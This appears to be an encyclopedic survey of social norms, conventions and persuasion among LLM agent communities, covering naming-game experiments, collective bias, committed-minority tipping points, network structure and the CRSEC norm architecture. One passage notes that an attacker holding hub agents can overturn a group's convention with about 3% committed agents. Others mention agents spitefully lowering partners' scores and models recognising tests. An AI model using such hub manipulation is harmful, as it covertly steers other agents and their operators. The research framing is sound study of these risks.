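# Social norms, exclusion and persuasion among autonomous AI agents

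## What agent communities are, and what counts as a norm, a sanction or persuasion

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, with some memory, toward a goal. Since 2023, researchers and companies have put agents in simulated towns, group chats, message boards and social networks made for agents, where they can read each other's messages and reply over time. The agents sharing such a space form an agent community. Its members settle on common ways of doing things, punish or shut out other members, and press each other and outsiders to act. Outsiders are all those the community affects who do not belong to it, including operators, the people or organisations that run an agent or the space it acts in.

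Words for human groups fit some cases in agent communities much better than others. The difference is easy to miss because a chat log from such a community can read very much like one from a human office.

### How an agent takes part

A language model by itself only continues a text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a second program, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes the prompt (the text the model receives), reads the model's answer, runs any tool the answer calls for, such as a web search or a file edit, and puts the result into the next prompt. The cycle then repeats with no person in between. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of such an agent: a profile with its role and standing instructions, a memory, a way of planning, and tools.

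The AI Village, a long-running project of the research initiative AI Digest, is an example of this loop. Its agents have their own virtual computers, email, a group chat and a common goal. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, each session opens with a prompt containing the agent's identity, a description of the Village, the available tools, the current goal, recent chat messages and the agent's memory file. The model reasons and takes one action, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions, it has to choose what to add to the memory file. When the file grows too long, the model summarises it and continues from the summary.

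Agents interact socially mostly through text. A rebuke affects another agent only if the harness includes it in that agent's prompt, and only for as long as it stays there or is kept in the next summary. Kozobarich observed that repeated summarising keeps conclusions but drops the doubts that belonged with them. In a community, an accusation could therefore remain after the evidence for it has been lost.

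Operators shape the loop through the standing instructions, and the effects can be hard to predict. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) changed only the file of operating rules for four agents on a social network, giving each high or low autonomy and a full or an empty memory. Their contradiction ratio, which the study treats as a sign of assertiveness, was between 4.84% and 6.99%, compared with 10.84% for an agent with the default file. One low-autonomy agent explored 11 topic forums, while the default agent explored 8. These figures are only suggestive because the study had a single agent per condition. Changes to the separate file that sets an agent's personality had larger effects.

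### Where the evidence comes from

Repeated games give a researcher the most control. Agents meet over many rounds, choose among a few moves and collect points. In the naming game, for instance, paired agents score when they pick the same word. The researcher can rerun the game many times, remove one channel of influence and see what changes. But the researcher also sets the agents' goals. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that prompts in this literature often tell agents to maximise their points, so the outcomes follow largely from the payoffs. These games show that agents can sustain a shared rule once they have a stake in it, but they reveal little about an agent doing procurement for a firm, whose only instruction may be to get a good deal.

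In simulated towns, more of the agents' behaviour comes from the models themselves, since nobody hands out points. The best-known example, from 2023, had 25 agents with written personas living in a small sandbox world. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes such simulations as the closest forerunners of today's public agent networks. But models trained on human stories can easily produce believable behaviour, so believability is a weak test. Models may also recognise the scenario. Anagnou and Salge discuss a simulation based on the El Farol Bar problem, a well-known puzzle about crowding. Some agents left the bar for the common good, but the models may simply have known the puzzle. Shortening the name to "Bar" did not change the behaviour, though the models could still have recognised the puzzle's structure.

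Public networks such as Moltbook, a forum that opened to agents in January 2026, let researchers study many agents run by real operators, but researchers cannot control who joins, what instructions an agent carries, or whether a person dictated a given post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that, despite the network's size, taking part on Moltbook hardly changed how individual agents behaved, and no lasting leaders or shared references formed.

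Agents in working groups like the AI Village use real tools, so their emails reach real charities and their mistakes have consequences. Kozobarich describes the Village as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. It has grown from four agents to 27, and its goal changes every one to three weeks, so there may be nothing to compare a striking episode with. As a partial remedy, Anagnou and Salge suggest rebuilding a system's state from its logs, replaying it with the channels between agents cut, and checking whether the pattern persists.

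### Telling the terms apart

Suppose five agents share a file store for a software project, and all start their file names with the date. This is a convention, because each agent prefers the date format as long as the others use it, and another format would have worked as well. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes conventions as cases of harmonious interests. An agent that names files its own way mainly hurts itself, because the others won't find its work, so they have little reason to punish it.

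An agent in a hurry gains by overwriting another agent's file, but the other agent loses work. Bicchieri argues that social norms grow out of this kind of conflict between what suits one member and what suits the group.

The prisoner's dilemma makes the difference exact. Let two agents each choose between making backups for both (cooperating) and leaving the work to the other (defecting), and rank the outcomes from best to worst as B, S, T and W. With no norm in place:

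- if both cooperate, each gets S;
- if both defect, each gets T;
- if only one defects, it gets B and the cooperator gets W.

Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with T. A lone defector is free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared good without contributing to it. A norm of cooperation changes the payoffs. Mutual cooperation now yields B, mutual defection yields S, and a lone defector drops to T because it can expect sanctions. Each agent now does best by matching what the other does. The group can therefore settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so agents may not follow a norm even when one formally exists.

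On Bicchieri's account, as *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) summarises it for machine agents, a norm needs two expectations: that enough others follow the rule, and that others think one should follow it and may punish a breach. A regular pattern of behaviour is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to.

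Whether a language model has expectations in this sense is disputed ground, and Anagnou and Salge avoid it by defining norms through behaviour alone. They propose three tests:

1. Does behaviour across the group become more uniform?
2. Does the pattern disappear when agents lose the means to reward or punish each other? (If it persists, it still counts as a norm provided the same community once enforced it.)
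3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns?

By these tests the naming game produces a norm, since an agent's partner loses points when their choices don't match. Bicchieri would call it a convention. Her distinction between the two is worth keeping for agents, because evidence that they match each other's choices is not evidence that they blame anyone for failing to match.

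*NormGym* (2026), a test in which a newcomer has to infer a community's hidden norm from the sanctions it sees, also specifies that norms are enforced by sanctions rather than physical constraints. A file permission that makes overwriting impossible is therefore not a norm.

| Term | Meaning | In the file store |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | A shared choice that each member prefers to follow as long as the others do | All agents start file names with the date |
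| Norm | A shared standard whose breach members treat as wrong and may sanction | Members treat overwriting a colleague's file as an offence |
| Sanction | A reward or penalty given in response to how a member behaved | One agent rebukes the overwriter, or thanks another for making a backup |
| Metanorm | A norm that members should punish those who fail to punish violations | Members rebuke an agent that saw the overwriting and let it pass |
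| Exclusion | Denying a member contact, resources, standing or membership | The group revokes the overwriter's access or stops answering its messages |
| Persuasion | Communication meant to change what another party believes or does, without force | An agent argues for switching from dates to version numbers |

The categories partly overlap. Exclusion is often a sanction, and Bicchieri lists ostracism among negative sanctions. But a group may also exclude a newcomer that has done nothing wrong. A public rebuke can punish its target and persuade bystanders. Editing another agent's memory file changes what that agent does without persuading it.

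### From formal logic to ordinary language

Computer scientists studied norms among software agents for decades before language models arrived. In much of that work the designer wrote the norms in deontic logic, a formal language with operators for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). Bădică and colleagues give the example O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park, which obliges agent A to pay a fee if it enters the park. A rule that forbids an agent to overwrite files it doesn't own in the file store might read F(agent, overwrite(file)) IF owner(file) ≠ agent. The agents' reasoning engines processed these rules directly. A monitoring program, or the other agents, detected breaches and imposed fines or exclusion. The designer could prove that certain bad states, such as gridlock, would never occur if the agents obeyed.

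The older field also had a bottom-up strand. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes how researchers in this strand wrote no rules, watched for regularities to arise from repeated local encounters, and declared a norm once enough agents followed one. The threshold has ranged from 35 to 100 per cent of agents, according to Anagnou and Salge. The experimenters had still designed the agents' learning mechanism and could inspect it.

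Language-model agents lack much of this transparency. A prompt may tell an agent to respect privacy, and its training already makes some conduct more likely, but what "respect" covers in a particular case depends on how the model interprets the word. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), which models people on language models, distinguishes explicit from implicit norms. Explicit norms are sentences in memory that someone can state and argue about. Implicit norms are held in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can fully put them into words. Deleting a line from a memory file removes an explicit norm but does not change the implicit ones.

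Sanctions also work differently. In classic systems, a fine typically lowered a score that the agent was built to maximise. Leibo and colleagues instead define a sanction as information from others that, once in an agent's context, reverses which of two acts the agent is more likely to perform. Everyone who reads a rebuke receives this information, so a sanction can teach bystanders too. Read strictly, the definition excludes a rebuke that has no effect, which would ordinarily be called a failed sanction. This matters in practice because agents may apologise and promise to improve without changing what they do. Anagnou and Salge therefore insist on measuring agents' actions rather than what agents write about them.

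### Three rival explanations

Suppose a log shows four agents rebuking a fifth for overwriting a file. The rule against overwriting may have developed through interaction, with one agent complaining after it lost work, others joining in, and complaining becoming usual. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, reserve "emergent" for patterns like this, in which purely local interactions produce group-wide coordination without a central institution.

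An agent that rebukes another may also be repeating its training data, since programmers have scolded each other in public for decades and models have trained on the results. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to the naming game. They showed the experiment's prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew the best move after a success, but fewer predicted that the game would converge. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the models they questioned all took the game to have two players, not a population. They argued that if each pair stuck with the first word it matched on, as the models recommend, this would block agreement across a larger group. Small committed minorities could also overturn a word the group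 had settled on, which would not be expected from a memorised script.

The reply is persuasive about how a particular group settles on its word, but it explains less about where the readiness to coordinate came from. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which models often abandoned a correct answer after reading a unanimous wrong one from simulated participants. These participants were only lines of text and could not reward or punish anyone. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the conformity sharply in Gemma-2 and Llama-3 but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2. This suggests that the models picked up from human text a habit of conforming that human communities once enforced, so the agents did not have to enforce it themselves.

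Finally, a person may have caused the rebuke by setting the payoffs, writing "protect the team's files" into the standing instructions, or dictating the message. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure direct human prompting on Moltbook from the rhythm of posts. Agents there typically wake on a timer every four or more hours, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. For 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between each account's posts by their mean. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts looked autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% looked human-influenced (above 1.0), while the rest were unclear. After a 44-hour shutdown that reset every login, irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, as one would expect if people were closely watching those accounts.

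This evidence is indirect. Timing was not associated with promotional content or with the profiles of the accounts' owners, and an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may still be pursuing aims its operator wrote in advance. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that no method can determine whether an individual post was autonomous or human-directed. That claim is compatible with Li's measure, which classifies accounts over many posts and cannot identify who was behind any single post.

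All three explanations can hold at once, to different degrees, and different interventions test each. If a fresh agent working alone is shown the log of the overwritten file and writes the same rebuke, the group's history added little. If the rebukes stop once someone deletes a line from the instructions, the operator was the source. If, over many runs, some groups with identical models and instructions punish overwriting while others tolerate it, the difference must come from what happened among the agents.

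## How agents settle on a shared convention

Researchers use the naming game to test, in a very simple setting, how much of a group's behaviour comes from interactions among its agents. Two agents at a time try to say the same name without being told which one to use, and researchers check whether the whole group settles on one name. Researchers ran the game with simple programs and human volunteers long before they tried it with language models.

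### The game, step by step

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, write the version for language models as a short algorithm. In the simplest form, where any agent can meet any other, it goes like this:

1. Every agent starts with an empty memory and a score of zero.
2. The program picks two agents at random.
3. Each of the two receives the rules, its remembered rounds and a list of allowed names, and picks one without seeing the other's pick.
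4. If the picks match, both agents gain 100 points. If they don't, both lose 50.
5. Each agent's memory gains an entry with its own pick, its partner's pick and the result. When the memory is full, the oldest entry drops out.
6. The program goes back to step 2, until nearly all recent pairs match or time runs out.

An agent earns points only by matching its current partner. It gets no reward for agreement across the group, and it never sees how popular a name is among the other agents.

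In a hypothetical example, four agents choose between two names, Q and M. Each agent remembers three rounds and picks the name its partners used most often, or the latest one if there is a tie. An agent with an empty memory guesses.

| Round | Pair | Picks | Points each | Next picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents 1 and 2 | Q and M (guesses) | −50 | Agent 1: M. Agent 2: Q |
| 2 | Agents 3 and 4 | M and M (guesses) | +100 | Both M |
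| 3 | Agents 1 and 3 | M and M | +100 | Both M |
| 4 | Agents 2 and 4 | Q and M | −50 | Agent 2: M. Agent 4: Q |
| 5 | Agents 2 and 3 | M and M | +100 | Both M |
| 6 | Agents 1 and 4 | M and Q | −50 | Both M |
| 7 | Agents 2 and 4 | M and M | +100 | Both M |

After round 6, all four agents would pick M, so none of them can meet an agent that picks Q. The lucky match in round 2 decided the outcome. If agents 3 and 4 had both guessed Q, the same pairings would have led the whole group to settle on Q.

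The longer memory matters because if agents remembered only one round, each would just copy its last partner. A mismatched pair would then swap names, and the number of agents using each name would never change.

The rule in the example is close to what game theorists call fictitious play. If b is the share of remembered partners who picked a given name, that name has an expected payoff of 100b − 50(1 − b), and the agent picks the name with the highest expected payoff. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that this rule described the choices of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash well, which suggests that the agents were predicting their partners' choices rather than simply repeating whatever had earned points before.

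### The 2025 experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), published in *Science Advances* as *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They used four models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, the last three all with 70 billion parameters. In the basic set-up, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters, and each copy remembered five rounds.

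At first, pairs rarely matched. Several letters stayed about equally common for a while, and then one quickly took over. With three of the models, groups agreed on a letter by population round 15. (A population round is longer for larger groups, so each agent plays about equally often per round whatever the group's size.) Groups of Llama-2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed at a similar speed, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet, but these tests used only Llama-3-70B, according to the supplement of the preprint *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024).

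The prompts did not tell agents that they belonged to a group, or hint that a group should agree. They described a "partnership game" of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2, and asked which name Player 1 should pick. The history listed every past partner as Player 2, so it looked like a record of one partner whose habits kept changing. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the names for each agent in every interaction to rule out an effect of list order.

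The researchers tested whether the models understood the game by replaying rounds and asking them about the rules, the history and the payoffs. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, although Llama-2 was poor at counting its own past choices. Models that understood the rules did not always cooperate. According to the preprint's supplement, some agents sometimes accepted a loss to lower their partner's score.

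The whole group agreed although no agent could see the whole group. This is more interesting than agreement within pairs, which is expected when agents earn points for matching. Agents may also converge without earning points. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports that hashtags such as "#collaboration" spread among 20 simulated GPT-4o agents that earned nothing for using them, though it describes this for a single run. A later section describes a mailbox convention that also spread on a real message board.

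### How unbiased agents make a biased group

In the experiment, some letters became the shared convention far more often than others, and the most common ones differed between models. If the letters were interchangeable, each should have become the convention about equally often.

Individual preference explains part of this. When Llama-3-70B agents could choose any letter, they overwhelmingly picked A from the start, and their groups settled on A. To remove such preferences, Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to Q and M, which all four models picked about equally often when their memory was empty. The groups still favoured M, settling on it in all 40 runs with each of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama-2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. The results for the three Llama models are very unlikely to be chance, but the Claude result is weak evidence by itself, since a fair coin would give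 a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and they traced it in Llama-3.1 by measuring how an agent's next pick depends on what it remembers:

| Remembered rounds (own pick, partner's pick) | Chance of picking M next |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| Q, M | 95.1% |
| M, Q | 0.5% |
| M, Q and then Q, M | 84.8% |
| Q, M and then M, Q | 54.9% |

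After one mismatch, an agent nearly always switches to the name its partner played, whichever name that was. After two mismatches in a row, the model no longer treats the two names alike. An agent that has just seen its partner play M plays M next 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the same history but the names swapped plays Q next only 45.1% of the time.

Averaged over the most likely memories, the chance of picking M is 48.7% after one round and 56.3% after two. If every agent independently picks M with probability 0.563, a random pair matches on M with probability 0.563² = 0.317 and on Q with probability 0.437² = 0.191, so matches on M outnumber matches on Q by about five to three. An agent that has just matched keeps using the same name more than 99% of the time, so the share of M rises further and the gap between the two kinds of match widens.

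The average after one round leaned slightly towards Q, so extrapolating from it would have predicted the wrong winner. The preprint's supplement also reports a test on Llama-3.1 without instruction tuning. The model initially picked each of two random strings about equally often but clearly favored one after a single round, so the effect does not require instruction tuning.

Every percentage in the table comes from asking a single model what it would do with a given history. Testing a model with every possible memory would reveal the lean, which a test with an empty memory misses. The lead author therefore goes too far in saying of the agents, in a university press release by Quadir, that "what they do together can't be reduced to what they do alone".

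A later paper from the same research group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), recorded a model's probability of choosing each name for every possible memory. With two names and five remembered rounds, there are only (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 possible memories. Simulated agents then chose names using these probabilities, and the results closely matched runs with live models. So the bias toward one name is already present in the individual model, and interaction produces the histories that trigger it and the feedback that amplifies it.

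### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

The feedback that establishes a convention also protects it. To measure how well, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one name, then introduced agents that always gave the other name. These agents are a committed minority, and the smallest share of them that flips the group is the critical mass. The group counted as flipped once 95% of the last 3N interactions matched, where N is the number of agents. For all models except Llama-3, this had to happen within 30 population rounds. Below the critical mass, the group stayed in a mixed state.

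The critical mass depended on the model and on which name was in place. The preprint's supplement gives the counts, with M as the stronger name:

| Model | Group size | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (41.7%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (20.8%) | 5 (20.8%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 16 (66.7%) | 11 (45.8%) |

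The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies too much for one percentage to summarize. The 2% figure is for the most easily overturned convention among those that needed a committed group at all, while the 67% for Llama-2 is a majority. The press release's claim that "small, committed groups" can tip a population fits Llama-3 much better than Llama-2. The well-known 25% figure comes from experiments with people, and theoretical models give figures from 10% to 40%.

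The counts are also rough. Each comes from ten runs, or three for Llama-3, and one agent in a group of 24 is about four percent of the group. The zero for Llama-3.1 means that a group started on Q moved to M without any committed agents, so Q was never a stable convention for that model.

### What changes with the size of the group

Flint and colleagues used their recorded probabilities to run the game in groups of two to about ten thousand agents. They did this for GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-70B. The agents chose between paired words, such as "her" and "his", instead of letters. The eleven pairs came from a test for stereotypes.

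Groups of 24 agents sometimes strengthened a preference the individual agents already had, and sometimes developed one where the agents had been neutral. Groups could also reverse a preference. Llama agents on their own leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups of different models could settle on different words even when the models' individual leanings were nearly the same. Groups of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

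As groups grew, the favoured word won more often, until it won every time. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of runs at four increasing group sizes. For Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", the outcome was already certain with two agents, but for QwQ agents choosing between "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome in groups of around 10,000.

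In a small group, a few lucky early matches can carry either word to victory, as in the four-agent example. In a large group the luck averages out and the model's lean decides. Flint and colleagues describe a group of unlimited size with the equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k, and the double sum counts those that arrive at it. Once every agent remembers only the same word, nothing changes, so full agreement on either word is a fixed point. It is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. For most models and word pairs, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable, or agreement on either word is stable and the group moves towards the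 favoured one from the usual starting point. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, and large groups never agree.

The outcome can therefore seem undetermined in a trial with 24 agents when it is already fixed at 10,000. This effect of group size also complicates one of Anagnou and Salge's tests for a norm, which is whether repeated runs settle on different patterns. Small groups of a model may pass this test while large groups of the same model fail it, because every large group settles on the same pattern.

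### What changes when agents have fixed neighbours

In the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other, but real agents usually deal with a limited set of contacts. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same recorded probabilities to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours.

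Agreement took up to twelve times as long when each agent had four fixed neighbours as when any two agents could meet. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 usually settled on the same word on every network, and both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in every run with 5,000 agents or more, but "he" won every run among 100,000 agents with four neighbours each. Fixed neighbours also helped large Llama groups agree on "young" or "old", which they never managed when any two agents could meet. They no longer agreed when the researchers kept reshuffling the neighbours, so the agreement must have depended on repeated contact between the same agents.

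Network structure has its largest effect on the critical mass. On a network with a few highly connected agents (hubs), the median critical mass was about 3% when the committed agents sat at the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. An attacker who controls the hubs only needs agents that keep repeating themselves, and doesn't have to use false content or hack any agents.

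With random placement among 10,000 agents, Passaro and colleagues found these median critical masses across the word pairs:

| Model | Favoured word, anyone can meet | Favoured word, four neighbours | Other word, anyone can meet | Other word, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
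| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

Having few neighbours made conventions clearly easier to overturn for GPT-4o and Phi-4, but made the favoured word harder to replace for Llama. A safety test in which every agent can meet every other may therefore overstate how robust a real system is, though the size and direction of the error depend on the model.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert provide an independent check, using another model and live queries. They placed 16 Gemini agents on eight networks, giving each agent three neighbours, and ran 432 games with ten letters. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model picked the letters about equally often. The prompt disclosed more than the one from 2025, telling each agent that it would be paired with another agent in every round. Agreement was less complete in this study. Networks made of tight clusters with few links between them retained more competing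 letters than evenly connected ones. Longer memory slowed settling in the evenly connected networks but made the clustered ones settle faster into a lasting split.

### Whether the agents were only recalling published experiments

Barrie and Törnberg's objection that the models may be reproducing experiments described in their training data applies to all of this work. They also found that the code of the 2025 experiment uses a rule from the older form of the game, in which an agent that matches its partner deletes every other word from its list. They argued that this rule makes repeated success trivial. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the rule is a standard part of the game. Later simulations by Flint and colleagues also weaken the complaint, because they keep both words available in every round and the groups still nearly always agree.

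The reply's strongest points about recall concern details that no published experiment could supply. Nothing in the literature on coordination games implies that M should beat Q, and the favoured name differs between models. A model following the textbook would also stick with an established name, yet Llama-3.1 groups abandoned Q without any push. The original team had also tried random six-character strings and reworded prompts, and the bias persisted. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that these changes hide the structure of the game. They would be convinced by a completely new game, or by experiments with strict control over the training data. They add that people have a similar problem, since economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others do.

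The objection is strong against the finding that agents learn to match, but much weaker against the collective bias and the critical masses, which vary in ways that recall would not predict. The bias still depends on training, because the lean towards M must come from the model's weights, which training determined even if no text about naming games was involved.

### The PIMMUR checks

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) extends the criticism to the whole field of simulated societies. The name stands for six checks: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. The September 2026 version reports an audit of 576 studies from 350 papers, in which 91.1% failed at least one check and only 14 passed all six.

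For the first three checks and for realism, the auditors recorded features of each study's design. For minimal control and unawareness, they gave the prompts to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. A study failed if at least three of the six found steering in its prompts or worked out what it was testing. The auditors did not rerun the naming game, but their definitions fit the 2025 experiment roughly as follows:

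| Check | What it requires | The 2025 naming game |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or role | Fails: identical copies with no personas |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher made up | Passes |
| Memory | Agents carry their history from round to round | Passes |
| Minimal control | No instruction produces the result by itself | Mixed: points reward matching, but nothing favours a name |
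| Unawareness | Models can't work out the aim from the prompt | Doubtful: most models recognise a coordination game |
| Realism | The comparison is with human data, not only with theory | Mixed: a theoretical model, plus thresholds from human experiments |

Failing a check can greatly affect an experiment's results. The auditors reran five other experiments under stricter conditions. In one, agents spread fake news after the prompt told them to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents believing the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents formed the patterns of friendship and enmity that a well-known social theory predicts. These balanced patterns fell from 61% to 34% once agents had diverse profiles and had to infer relationships from conversation. Agents' tendency to follow the majority also weakened. Only one of the five results held up: friendship networks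 still had a few members with far more ties than the rest.

*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts from its checks studies that ask how a collective of machines behaves, as opposed to what it reveals about people. Ashery and colleagues say that their agents do not stand in for humans, so their main results still hold as findings about the models: groups agree on a name, favour particular names and give way to committed minorities of the measured sizes. The press release's claim that the agents reach consensus "much like human communities" does have to pass the checks, and identical agents playing a game they probably recognise are poor evidence for it.

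Models recognizing the purpose of an experiment may become a bigger problem with newer models. The six recent models identified it in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot review. The pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the difference may come from the choice of studies.

None of these naming-game experiments used a model released in 2026. Even Passaro and colleagues, writing in October 2026, used probabilities recorded from GPT-4o and its contemporaries. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from a different game. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents scripted histories of how their group had shared out points, and all fifteen OpenAI models tested, up to GPT-6 Astra, followed the behaviour they had seen. Newer models therefore still have the tendency to copy that conventions depend on. It is unknown how large a committed minority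 they would resist, and the older models differ too much to give more than a little basis for a guess.

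## How a shared habit becomes a rule

When 30 copies of one model came online together to build a computer game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives this as an example of how alike such agents are. The name was a shared habit, but choosing a different one broke no rule.

To turn a habit into a norm, agents need a representation of the rule that they can apply to new cases. They also have to expect others to follow it, recognise a breach when they see one, and adjust their own plans. An agent can do some of these things without the others. For example, it may state a rule correctly and then ignore it, or follow a rule without noticing when others break it.

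Recent benchmarks mostly test whether a model can work out the rule. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) shows a model a group chat in which the others follow an unstated local norm, then adds a message that forces the model to respond. *NormGym* uses deliberately arbitrary norms, so a newcomer can't rely on what it learned in training. A newcomer can narrow down the possible rules by watching agents comply, but a sanction shows directly which act the community objects to.

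Agents can also write rules down, such as the HOLD and VETO rules of an unauthorised message board, but a written rule isn't yet a norm. Agents in the simulated towns of Emergence World voted on laws that nothing forced them to obey, according to 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026).

### One rule in the CRSEC architecture

*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to build most of these parts into software. Its architecture, CRSEC, has four modules: Creation and Representation, Spreading, Evaluation, and Compliance. Most steps are separate prompts to a language model. A ban on indoor smoking passes through the modules as follows.

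**Creation and Representation.** At the start, only a few agents have rules. These are norm entrepreneurs, agents that campaign for a standard of behaviour. A prompt gives the model an entrepreneur's description and asks for rules that fit it. Each rule becomes a record with five fields:

| Field | Content for the smoking ban |
|---|---|
| Text | "No smoking indoors" |
| Importance, from 1 to 100 | 90, say |
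| Type | Injunctive (what one ought to do), not descriptive (what most people do) |
| Activated | True |
| Valid | True |

A rule guides an agent's behaviour only while both of the last two fields are true. Ren and colleagues call such a rule qualified.

Rules spread through conversation and observation. An agent's model is prompted to compare what the agent sees with its qualified rules. If the agent has a rule against smoking in the café and sees another agent light a cigarette there, the model should report a conflict. An entrepreneur then always starts a conversation, while an ordinary agent may keep quiet if it is described as shy. After the conversation, the listener's model looks for rules in what the two agents said and stores any it finds in the same format, with the last two fields set to false. Agents can also extract rules from their own thoughts about what they have observed,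 so a smoker could learn of the ban without anyone mentioning it.

**Evaluation.** The new rule becomes qualified if it passes four checks. It must match the conversation or thought it came from, not duplicate a qualified rule, have the right type, and not conflict with a qualified rule.

The last check is weaker than it looks because ordinary agents start without any stored rules, so a new rule initially has nothing to conflict with. An agent's fondness for smoking is part of its description, not a stored rule, so it can't block a smoking ban. This gives an advantage to whichever agents speak up first.

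When the importance scores of an agent's rules total more than a set threshold, the model groups related rules and replaces each group with a more general one. The new rule's score is a weighted average of the scores of the rules it replaces. If "no smoking indoors" scores 90 with a weight of 0.6 and "smoke in designated areas" scores 80 with a weight of 0.4, the combined rule scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86.

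**Compliance.** The prompts for planning the agent's day and for breaking each plan into actions both include its qualified rules. Including them in the second prompt covers any rules the agent has picked up since making the plan. The agent may still decide to break a rule at either step.

Bicchieri's account of norms requires that agents expect others to follow the rule, but CRSEC doesn't record this expectation. A CRSEC agent could keep obeying the smoking ban after everyone else had dropped it, so its rule is closer to a widely shared personal principle than to a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

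### The test in Smallville

Ren and colleagues tested CRSEC in Smallville, the sandbox town built for a 2023 simulation of 25 agents. They used ten agents, three of them entrepreneurs, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All three entrepreneurs favoured quiet and a ban on indoor smoking, but one opposed tipping. The ordinary agents had mixed preferences. Each run covered two simulated days in a café, took about a week and cost more than $500.

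At 9:00 on the first day, for example, an agent sensitive to smoke told a smoker named Carlos about the harm smoking does. Carlos apologised and put out the cigarette, then lit another one 12 minutes later. This time an entrepreneur said that smoking in the café was strictly prohibited. By 9:17 the ban had passed the four checks and become one of Carlos's own rules. On the second day Carlos took the rule into account when planning and reminded another smoker of it. A researcher who stopped reading the log at the apology would have concluded too early that a norm had formed.

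*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* reports that in all five runs, every agent had adopted and was following the smoking ban and the rule about quiet by the end of the second day. Conflicts rose at first, when agents discovered their differences, and then almost disappeared. Tipping took longer to establish, perhaps because failing to tip is less disruptive than smoking. Agents also came to share a rule about maintaining a healthy environment, which was not in any agent's description or starting rules.

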